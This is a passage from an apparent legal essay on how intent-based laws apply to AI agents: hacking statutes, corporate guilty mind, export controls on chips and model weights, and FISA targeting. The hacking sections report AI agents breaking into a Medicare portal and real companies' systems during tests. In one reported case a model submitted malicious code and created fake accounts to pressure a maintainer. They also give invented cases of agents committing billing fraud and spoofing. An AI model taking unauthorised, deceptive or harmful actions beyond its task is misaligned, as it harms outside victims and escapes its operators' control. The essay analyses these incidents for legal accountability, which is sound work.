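- intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization and obtaining information
- accessing one with intent to defraud
- knowingly transmitting code and so intentionally causing damage
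- intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage as a result

As with wiretapping, the first offence does not require malice, so a student who reads a professor's email out of curiosity commits it.

Cohen and colleagues think two older cases could help a prosecutor. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld Morris's conviction for releasing a self-replicating program that spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), Porsche's remote software update caused unintended damage to a vehicle's system, and the court found that the owner had adequately alleged intent. But in the AI incidents, the access itself was unplanned. In both older cases the access was deliberate and only the damage was unplanned, since Morris released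 a program built to spread to other people's machines and Porsche meant to send its update.

The fourth offence looks more promising because it covers recklessness. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a company might be reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, sets it a hacking task and leaves it some connection to the outside world. That may well be reckless, but in the clause they quote, recklessness applies to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. A prosecutor who could show only that the company was reckless about the break-in could not prove the offence.

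Australian law has a similar requirement. Section 478.1 of the federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, and section 477.2 covers unauthorised modification of data. The law firm Sparke Helmore says the prosecution must prove that a person intended to cause the access or modification, which could be difficult if a model acts on its own. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie calls AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences. The prosecutor has to show that whoever deployed the agent had the intention or knowledge.

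### The Medicare breach

OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent had to find figures on Australia's spending on medicines, according to *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

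OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or deleted data. The company says its models took "actions we did not intend". If so, the instruction was as innocent as the purchasing clerk's request about the joinery. Even if the access counted as intentional, the CFAA's recklessness clause would fit this breach poorly because there was no obvious damage.

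### Models that were told it was a simulation

Unlike OpenAI in the Medicare test, Anthropic did ask its Claude models to hack. It measures their hacking skills by giving them a fictional scenario and asking them to retrieve hidden data from a target machine. In four incidents, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and they got into real organisations' systems.

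In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly called their surroundings a simulation. In September, after closer study, Anthropic revised this judgement and concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning", which led them to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

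The three models that Anthropic studied in depth behaved quite differently. The last column shows how the law might treat a human security tester who had done the same.

| Model | What Anthropic found | A human tester in the same position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It kept calling its surroundings simulated, and in replays it stopped only when the evidence to the contrary was unambiguous | Looks reckless, and perhaps wilfully blind |
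| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised that the target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target | Could claim an honest mistake about permission |
| An internal research model | It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped once it realised its mistake | Probably had no guilty intent before that moment |

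The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says what an agent understood may affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, but does not by itself satisfy or defeat any legal test of intent.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July during a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm followed.

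AISI then recreated the exercise in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models. A court trying to establish what such a model "knew" could therefore find that its conduct conflicts with its replies. One advantage of current law is that it looks for a human's state of mind instead.

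### User, deployer and developer

One organisation often filled several roles in these incidents. OpenAI, for example, developed the Medicare agent, ran it and gave it the task. To separate the roles, suppose a health economist at a charity asks an AI research assistant how much Australia spends on a diabetes drug. A small software firm sells the assistant, which runs on a large developer's model. The assistant finds that the public tables are incomplete, so it breaks into the server behind them.

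The user is the economist, who only wanted a number. Breaking in was not her purpose, and she knew about it only if she was watching. But if the assistant reports that the server has refused it access and offers to "try another way in", and she clicks "continue", a prosecutor can argue that she adopted the break-in as her means. Even without such a message, she might be reckless if the assistant had broken in last month and she gave it a similar task anyway. Most users never read an agent's intermediate steps, so they will usually have the best defence.

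The software firm, as deployer, chose the assistant's tools and permissions. It wants to sell research, not stolen data. An instruction never to bypass access controls would be good evidence that the firm neither wanted nor expected a break-in, but it would also suggest that someone there had thought about the danger. A firm that gave no such instruction looks more careless but possibly less aware of the danger.

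AISI was in a similar position when it ran Anthropic's model without expressly forbidding it to deceive outsiders. It explained, according to Cyber Daily, that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training. But the activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. AISI could answer that a model escaping from a closed environment is a different danger from one attacking strangers over a connection the tester provided. That answer is reasonable for July 2026 but would be much less convincing from a tester today.

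Of the parties involved, the developer knows the model best but knows least about the economist. Anthropic says its earlier published reports on its models described milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness. One model searched for users' credentials, and another rationalised price-fixing in a business test. Anthropic also says it found no sign of misconduct this severe in its checks before release. So it had general knowledge of a tendency, like a developer who knows that its model will compile a file on some private person somewhere.

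A developer's general knowledge of the risk can become quite specific, however. When Anthropic recreated part of the incidents in a simulated exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A developer that saw the first figure and then ran Mythos 5 in the same exercise with a live internet connection would be close to practical certainty that the model would take such an action. The figure is weak evidence about the economist's request, since Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. The Medicare breach is a reason not to rely too heavily on that assessment, although it involved another company's agent with reduced safeguards.

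A prosecutor could also argue that Anthropic did intend a break-in during the hacking exercises, and that its models merely hit the wrong computer. Criminal law often treats someone who shoots at one person and kills another as having intended the death. But the shooter had a guilty intention, whereas Anthropic meant its models to attack a machine they had permission to attack.

### When an earlier incident counts as a warning

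Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, so an earlier incident helps the prosecution only if somebody had noticed it. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays a New York Times report of at least four further incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked or tried to break into government and university websites without being told to. The May attempt came before the Medicare breach, but OpenAI began reviewing its models' behaviour only after the July attacks, and its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. Unless someone at OpenAI knew about the May attempt by mid-June, it does not show that the company consciously disregarded a risk in June.

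After July, the whole industry had been warned. Legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect that more frequent incidents would make it easier to argue that a breach was foreseeable. Foreseeability is a negligence concept, but widely reported incidents also make it hard for a company's engineers to claim that they never thought of the danger.

Companies therefore have an incentive not to look for incidents, like the director who never asked how an AI system was winning over investors. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further incidents, and OpenAI says its review covered "billions" of runs. A prosecutor could use what they learned against them after the next incident. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document their risk assessment before they reduce any safeguards, as a defence against a charge of recklessness. But a prosecutor could also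 use that document to convict them, because a memo that lists attacks on outside systems as a risk proves that its author knew about the risk. The memo therefore helps only if the precautions were good.

### How a company acquires a guilty mind

A company can intend something only through people. In US law, it may be criminally liable for what an employee does on its behalf within the scope of the job. *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) quotes an appeals court's statement that corporate guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". (*Scienter* is another term for a guilty state of mind.) If an OpenAI engineer had told the agent to get past the portal's controls, a prosecutor could attribute the engineer's intent to OpenAI. If no employee wanted or knew about the break-in, the prosecutor would have no employee's intent to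 attribute to the company. Lawyers also call a person who acts for a company its "agent", but the shared name does not make an AI agent one in this legal sense.

Peterson and Nolette, who defend companies for a living, illustrate the problem with two invented cases.

In the first, a struggling hospital uses an AI agent to assign billing codes to treatments and invoice the federal government. The hospital programs it to maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law. After some months, the agent determines that the hospital needs more income to survive, and it starts assigning false codes that inflate the bills. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who acts "knowingly and willfully".

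In the second, a small trading firm lets an agent trade while its human traders are away. The firm tells the agent to obey securities law. But the firm doesn't know that the agent learned from a version of the US Code that predates the 2010 ban on spoofing. Spoofing means placing bids or offers with the intent to cancel them before anyone accepts, which can mislead other traders about demand. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it on a large scale.

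Peterson and Nolette argue that no human in either case acted knowingly or wilfully. At worst, somebody was negligent in training or checking the agent, which is not enough for these crimes. Constitutional due process generally prevents a court from imprisoning a manager just for being in charge. The companies are probably not liable either, because no employee had the required intent.

A human trader who had read the same outdated law book would have little defence, because "knowingly" ordinarily requires knowledge of the facts, not of the law. The firm escapes liability because only a piece of software planned to cancel the bids. Spoofing is an especially hard case for the law because intent is part of the definition of the conduct, not just a condition for punishing it.

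The hospital's defence would weaken over time, because its finance director would presumably notice that income had risen while the number of patients had not. If the director found the false codes and let the agent continue, the hospital would then have a guilty employee. But a computer break-in may be over within an hour, before any employee learns of it.

Peterson and Nolette add that even if the law treated an agent's intent as real, nobody could reliably discover it, because the agent's decision process is largely opaque. Anthropic's investigation suggests this is slightly too pessimistic, since its researchers could read the models' written reasoning and rerun the models with altered evidence. But Anthropic changed its mind about the incidents within two months, even though it had far better access to the models than a prosecutor would.

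Australia's Criminal Code also lets prosecutors prove a company's fault by showing that its corporate culture tolerated or led to the offence. A laboratory that routinely ran agents without limits or supervision might therefore be guilty even if no individual engineer was.

### "Someone chose to run it"

Many people find it absurd that nobody might be guilty when someone built the agent, removed its safeguards and started it. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company", and that preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. An expert on the science news site Scimex (2026) warned that "The AI went rogue" must not be used to shift responsibility. Pixel Envy's *Who Is Legally to Blame for Autonomous A.I. Hacks?* objects that obviously illegal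 acts seem to become a grey area when a highly valued AI company is responsible.

These critics are right that the companies are responsible in an ordinary sense, but to establish the crime, a prosecutor has to prove that they intended to access a computer without permission, not only that they intended to run the agent. Similarly, a farmer who burns stubble on a windy day chooses to light the fire, but does not thereby intend to burn down the neighbour's barn. The neighbour can sue him for negligence, and he may have committed a crime of reckless damage. The hacking offences described above have no equivalent for reckless access. A teenager running an agent from a bedroom could in principle use the same defence as OpenAI.

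Sometimes deciding to run an agent does include deciding to access the computer. In March 2026, a federal court applying the CFAA barred Perplexity, an AI company, from deploying its browser agent to help Amazon users shop (Wu, 2026). Perplexity sent the agent to Amazon on purpose, so there was no question of whether the agent had gone there without being told to.

Dana McKay of RMIT University in Melbourne makes a better argument for blaming developers. She told Information Age that calling the behaviour "misaligned" is "a bit disingenuous", because the models are "programmed to overcome obstacles". An access control is an obstacle, so a developer that rewards persistence in training has some reason to expect its agents to attack one eventually. But a developer can want an agent to be persistent without wanting it to break into Medicare, so McKay's point supports a finding of recklessness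 much more than one of intent.

Victims can sue for negligence without proving intent. The CFAA also lets victims sue, but only for losses caused by a violation of the statute, so they would again have to prove intent. Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to turn to civil statutes in the meantime, some of which allow double or triple damages. Even triple damages would be small if the loss was small, and the Medicare breach apparently did little measurable damage. In the longer term, they suggest that legislators could require only negligence for some crimes, or no particular state of mind at all. Legislators could also punish people for exposing others' computers to the risk of a break-in, as endangerment offences do for physical risks.

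### What the authorities did

Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement, according to Lowenstein Sandler. A month before the intrusion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to access computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues warn that companies may now face liability "that did not exist just a few months ago". That seems too strong, because an executive order can change prosecutors' priorities but cannot remove the word "intentionally" from the statute. As of August 2026, Cohen and colleagues knew of no court that had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

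California already had a law that requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. KQED reports that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of safety test from which OpenAI's models escaped. In Britain, AISI stopped its agents' activity within about an hour of a security alert, worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what they had left behind, and no longer gives agents internet access by default in its hacking tests. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of its four incidents.

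OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to the Australian government on 10 September, about a month after recording it internally. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then ordered a forensic investigation and expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). Albanese promised "legal consequences" and said a taskforce would consider law enforcement and new legislation. Government agencies also began a rapid review. While investigations continued, Services Australia would not say whether it would ask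 for a prosecution.

The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and Information Age reports that new national standards may require AI companies to report accidental hacks. This duty would apply whether or not anyone intended the break-in. The reports would also create a dated record of what each company knew about its agents, which prosecutors now have to piece together from internal emails and logs.

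## Export controls: what a seller knows about how AI will be used

A dated record of what a company knew would also matter in export control law, where a seller may need a government licence because of what it knows about someone else's plans. A firm that sells industrial pumps abroad can usually ignore what its buyers do with them, but if it knows that a pump is going to a chemical weapons plant, it needs permission to ship it. This knowledge standard avoids some of the trouble with the stalking and hacking statutes, because the government doesn't have to prove that the seller wanted to cause harm. The standard is harder to apply to general-purpose AI than to a pump, which does one thing. A company that supplies computing power for a general-purpose model would have to know how people its customer has not yet met will use an unfinished product.

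### Lists and catch-all rules

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They control some items because of what the items are, and others because of what the buyer will do with them.

BIS keeps a list of controlled items, defined by their technical features. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, an AI chip is in the most tightly controlled category if its "total processing performance" is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if that performance is also high enough for the chip's area. The score is roughly the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a data centre chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so it is on the list whatever the buyer plans to use it for.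 Whether a listed chip needs a licence depends mostly on where it is going and who owns the recipient.

Part 744 of the regulations contains "catch-all" rules, which can require a licence even for an item that is not on any list, such as the pump. They apply if the exporter knows that the item is for a prohibited end use, such as making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for a prohibited end user, such as the military intelligence service of certain countries. While the list is a capability test, the catch-all rules are an unusual kind of intent test because they depend on what the seller knows about the buyer's aim.

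BIS can fine a company that ships a listed chip without the necessary licence even if the company honestly misread the list, although a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. Under a catch-all rule, by contrast, a company that honestly didn't know the end use may never have needed a licence.

### What counts as knowledge

Part 772 of the regulations defines "knowledge" broadly, to include both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. This definition is closer to the Model Penal Code than to the Supreme Court's stricter version of wilful blindness in *Global-Tech*.

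The words "future occurrence" matter a great deal for AI because an exporter has to judge what a buyer will do later, and a buyer of computing power may not have decided yet. Someone accused of handling stolen goods, by contrast, has to have known a fact about the past, which was either true or false at the time.

BIS makes this judgement easier with a list of warning signs, or "red flags". If there are none, an exporter can generally rely on what its customer says about the end use, but if there is one, the exporter has to ask more questions before going ahead. It must not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to change the subject when a customer begins to describe a military project.

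### The May 2025 statement on training

On 13 May 2025, BIS explained how the catch-all rules apply to AI training. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concerns training for companies with headquarters in Macau or in the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Three activities may need a licence:

- exporting advanced chips to anyone, including a foreign cloud provider, while knowing that the provider will use them to train models for such a company
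- transferring chips that are already abroad to a new user or a new use, while knowing that they will serve to train models for such a company
- providing support or services as a "U.S. person", which includes American companies, while knowing that the work may assist such training

These descriptions apply only if the exporter, transferor or US person knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or by military intelligence. Without that condition, they would seem to cover training any model for any Chinese company, even a model that sorts parcels. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent also reads the BIS statement as requiring this knowledge in *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A supplier must therefore know something about both the customer and the finished model, and knowledge about the model is much harder to get.

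BIS says that access to advanced chips for training "has the potential to enable" these uses in China. That is surely true of any chip that can train a capable model, but the definition of knowledge requires a high probability, which is much more than a potential. "Military intelligence" is also narrower than "military". The regulations define a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services, so a supply depot that uses a chatbot to order boots would not normally count.

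Cassidy Levy Kent lists several of the warning signs that BIS published with the statement:

- The customer bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when the US first restricted them.
- It is vague about where it or its parent company is based.
- It has no apparent legitimate need for so many chips.
- Its address resembles one on a US list of restricted parties.

These are good signs of a front company. They are much less useful for predicting how a model will be used, because a real start-up with a genuine address and an obvious need for chips can still sell its model to an army.

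BIS also warns that it may add a foreign company to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named parties, for training models that *could* support weapons or military intelligence uses, even if the company broke no rule. A foreign cloud provider can therefore lose its supply of American chips even if it shows that it did not know how the AI would be used.

### A cloud provider, a start-up and an army

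Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia imports 2,000 H100 chips from an American supplier and rents them to a start-up in Shenzhen. The start-up trains a general-purpose model that translates, writes code and answers customers' questions. Months later, an army reconnaissance unit begins using the model to sort reports from its drones.

| Date | What the provider knows | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
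| March 2025: it imports the chips | Businesses in the region want to rent computing power | No, since it has no Chinese customer and knows of no prohibited use |
| July 2025: the start-up begins training | A Chinese company is training a general-purpose model | No, since it knows of no weapons or military intelligence use |
| February 2026: the start-up puts the model on sale | Almost anyone might buy it, including the army | Probably not, since a possible buyer is not a highly probable one |
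| June 2026: a newspaper reports that the reconnaissance unit uses the model | The model has a military intelligence user | Not for the finished training, but perhaps for training the next version |
| 19 November 2026: a new BIS rule takes effect | Its customer is Chinese and rents a large amount of computing power | Yes, whatever the model is for |

In June 2026, the provider knows what it needed to know a year earlier. The training is over, and returning the chips would not take the model away from the army. But if the start-up is already training a second version on the same chips, the provider has good reason to expect the unit to adopt that one too.

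Even then, renting out the chips may not count as an export or a transfer. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The May 2025 statement treats a change of end user as a transfer, which is hard to reconcile with the older opinions if the chips never leave the provider's building. The rule on US persons avoids this difficulty. An American engineer who keeps the cluster running and has read about the customer in the newspaper might need a licence, even if her employer did not need one for the rental.

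The result also depends on small differences in what people said. If the start-up's founder had told a salesman in July 2025 that the reconnaissance unit had already ordered the model, the provider would probably have had knowledge from the beginning. If they had discussed only prices, the provider would have been legally safer. The ban on self-blinding is meant to remove this advantage, but investigators would have to show that the provider deliberately avoided the subject rather than simply failing to raise it.

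The catch-all rule would work better if the start-up had rented the chips to adapt a model to drone reports. The training data would show the purpose, and the provider might notice it before the work was finished.

### Controlling the model whatever its use

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried a rule that did not require anyone to predict how an export would be used. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world. It also created the first export control on AI model weights, the parameters that a developer obtains by training.

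ArentFox Schiff explains that the control covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. Developers needed a licence to export these weights, regardless of the recipient or the intended use. BIS would presume approval for companies from 18 countries, including Japan, Germany and the UK, and presume denial for everyone else. The control also covered foreign developers that had trained their models on certain advanced chips subject to US controls.

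BIS gave several reasons for controlling exports to friendly countries too. Model designs are often public or easy to copy, so someone who steals the weights gets most of what the developer paid for. BIS saw some risk of theft or diversion even with a trustworthy buyer in an allied country, and it cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in places where no licence was needed. An end-use test does little against theft, because even accurate knowledge of an honest customer's plans doesn't show what a thief will do. BIS also noted that, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it is meant to focus on technologies "capable of being used to pose a serious national security threat".

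Published weights were exempt because the regulations do not apply to published technology. The threshold also rose with the best published model. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer operations than that would no longer need a licence. A developer that further trained a published model came under the control only if the extra training was very large.

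Under this exemption, a company that needed a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse, to send its closed weights to one Brazilian bank could instead publish them for everyone, including the reconnaissance unit. The practical defence of the exemption is that requiring a licence for something anyone can download achieves nothing. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work, though only at the right chokepoints.

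The cloud provider in Malaysia would also have been expected to ask about its customer's plans. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text, contains a new red flag for companies that rent out computing power. If they helped a customer from outside the 18 countries train a model above the threshold, they were supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export it, so a rule based on compute still depended partly on intent when the model belonged to someone else.

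### Why BIS withdrew the rule, and what replaced it

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule. According to Cassidy Levy Kent, BIS said the rule burdened industry, damaged relations with countries it had treated as "second-tier", and "stifled American innovation". These objections are to how many buyers the rule covered, and they don't show that the 10^26 threshold was a poor measure of danger. Nobody enforced the rule, so there is no record of how well it worked.

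The May statement on training appeared at the same time, so for the next year and a half the United States relied on its chip lists and on what suppliers knew. Remote access was the obvious weakness. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips they could not import.

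BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and adds a new kind of knowledge test. Companies need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country. This applies even if they know nothing about any weapons use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a total processing performance of 12 million, counted across one data centre or several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s, so the 2,000 in the example are well above it.

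The new rule deals better with the timing in the example. It still depends on knowledge at the time of the transaction, but a provider that starts to serve Chinese customers on this scale after importing the chips needs a licence for the change. A data centre that was already doing so has 90 days to get a licence if it wants to continue. BIS also expects companies to investigate who owns their customers without waiting for a red flag.

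This version of the test is much easier to apply, because a provider can look up a customer's owner and count its own chips. But a supplier needs a licence even when the customer is a Chinese company training a model to detect crop disease, and a provider may not notice a Chinese army unit hidden behind a genuine-looking firm in another country. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the crop company may still get its chips.

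The rule makes one exception based on use, for "commercial recommender systems" such as those that online shops and social media companies run, because BIS does not consider them the same security threat. A video app that rents 5,000 chips to recommend clips could use them to train a language model when fewer people are watching. The provider would then have to know what its customer was doing with the chips, which is the earlier problem on a smaller scale.

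The export control category for model weights no longer exists, so a developer that sends closed weights abroad mainly has to consider the catch-all rules. The chip lists remain, but BIS can change the practical effect of a listing without changing the list. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

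### Over-reach, evasion and obsolescence

A compute threshold covers far more harmless activity than an end-use test. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Swiss hospital group that wanted to run a covered model on its own servers would have faced a presumption of denial, since Switzerland was not among the 18 favoured countries. An end-use test would not restrict the hospital group. In practice, though, such a test can also block harmless activity, because a cautious cloud provider that cannot tell which start-ups will sell to an army may refuse them all.

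The two tests are also open to different kinds of evasion. A customer can defeat an end-use test by lying, or by not deciding on a use until later. A threshold is harder to evade by lying, but a developer can stop slightly below it, or train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one and get much of its ability with far fewer operations. Outsiders also can't easily check the number of operations, which is recorded mainly in the developer's own logs. Chips are easier to count, which is one advantage of the November rule, though a customer could still try renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers.

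The start-up in the example would have stayed below the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold without trying. Its 2,000 chips, working at about 40% of their top speed for seven months, would perform roughly 1.5 × 10^25 operations, less than a sixth of the threshold. Its weights would not have needed a licence, although the worldwide chip controls could have applied when the provider imported the hardware. The November rule has the opposite problem, since 760 H100s working at the same speed would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS says it is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them, which partly explains the lower figure.

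Compute thresholds become outdated, while an end-use test such as "used to build a nuclear weapon" will mean much the same in 20 years. Developers learn to get more ability from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more models that can do dangerous things. Larger budgets and faster chips also push more ordinary models over the threshold. (The EU AI Act's lower compute threshold has the same problem.) Letting the threshold rise with the best published model keeps the rule from controlling what is already freely available, but it does nothing about dangerous models below the threshold.

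It seems better to use a threshold to decide when a seller must apply for a licence, and the end use to decide whether the government should grant it. Officials would then judge the buyer's purpose, which they are best able to do because they can consult intelligence reports about a start-up's military contacts that a cloud provider's sales department cannot. However, there would be many more applications, and sellers would have to trust officials to decide them quickly and fairly.

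### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The technologies concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, in the magazine South Reviews (2026), describes the main criteria, which combine technical features, training data and use.

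| Criterion | Export prohibited | Export restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Technical features | None on their own | Core technology of models with at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten; agents that meet certain performance figures |
| Training data | Models trained on the country's "core data" | Models trained on its "important data" |
| Use | High-performance agents used only or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | None among the main criteria for models |

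The 10^26 figure is the same as in the abandoned American rule, and any one of the three technical features is enough. The criteria for agents include the ability to break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with a given success rate and the ability to coordinate at least 60 agents at once. These criteria test capability more directly than a count of training operations, since they measure what the system does, but they may go out of date faster.

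Unlike the American use test, China's appears to concern what an agent already does for the country's own infrastructure, armed forces and government, so an exporter can check it without guessing what a foreign buyer will do. It protects secrets more than it prevents misuse. The words "only or mainly" leave out an agent that both the army and thousands of businesses use, much as "primarily useful" leaves general-purpose assistants out of the American ban on spying devices.

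Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes a researcher who sees the separate treatment of "core" and "important" models as combining regulation with end use. That description fits the agents better than the models. For models, "core" and "important" refer to the training data, which is weak evidence of what a buyer wants.

Two other entries show how hard it is to keep purpose out of a technical list. According to South Reviews, the draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, but would only restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. A model that is good at one will often be good at the other. "Malicious" also describes what someone means to do with the code, and a security company may write attack code to test its client's defences.

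Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the draft exempts technology that is already public, including through open-source release. South Reviews notes that the open versions of the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would be exempt although both have more than 2 trillion parameters, whereas Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 would not. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the world's top ten, and it would also be exempt because its weights are public. The top-ten criterion doesn't need updating as models improve, but a company's need for a licence could change as soon as a competitor releases a better model.

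The draft also doesn't cover access to models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. A Chinese developer would apparently not need permission to let a foreign customer query a restricted model, but would need it to install an unpublished one on the customer's servers abroad. The United States, by contrast, has just restricted remote access to chips. The difference makes sense if Beijing's main worry is losing the technology. South Reviews connects the draft to Manus, an AI agent company that developed its product in China and then moved to Singapore. Manus agreed to be bought by Meta, but the Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026.

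The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Until a final version takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad, or before a foreign owner takes control of them, and must state in the registration what the technology is for. As under the GDPR, an exporter of a general-purpose model could truthfully state a purpose as broad as "answering questions, translating and writing code". The ministry would then learn very little about who will use the model.

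## Surveillance limits that cover only intentional use

American law limits what the country's own armed forces and spies may do, partly with an intent test. Under one large surveillance programme, US intelligence agencies may not target Americans, but they may keep some of the messages Americans exchange with foreign targets. In March 2026, OpenAI and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, put a similar test into a contract for AI. Such a test is hard to apply to a model that can examine millions of Americans while looking for a few foreigners.

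### Choosing a target

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over foreigners' communications without a separate court order for each person. Once a year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the agencies' rules and the kinds of intelligence they want. Officials choose the individual targets themselves, by phone number or email address.

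Under the U.S. Code's *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States*, the agencies "may not intentionally target" anyone they know to be in the United States, or a "United States person" abroad. United States persons, called "Americans" below, are citizens, permanent residents and some American companies and associations. To target an American, the agencies generally need an individual court order, based on probable cause, under other parts of FISA.

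Suppose an intelligence agency targets an arms dealer in Istanbul. The dealer emails a freight agent in Baltimore about a shipment and a cousin in Ohio about a wedding. The agency receives both conversations, although it targeted neither American. Officials call this "incidental" collection, but it is not accidental, because the agency knows that some of its targets write to Americans. "Minimization" rules restrict how the agency may keep, use and share what it learns about those Americans. For example, a report on the dealer would normally refer to the freight agent only as "a U.S. person".

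If the analyst targets the dealer in order to read the freight agent's email, that is reverse targeting, which the statute forbids. But the agency would receive the same messages whatever the analyst's reason. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, says officials must explain in writing why they expect each target to yield foreign intelligence. This requirement would expose an analyst who had no good reason to target the dealer, but it would do much less to expose one who had both a good reason and a forbidden one.

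The ban on reverse targeting also covers only attempts to reach "a particular, known person" in the United States. It does not clearly cover an analyst who hopes to collect Americans' communications but has no particular person in mind.

### Searching for Americans afterwards

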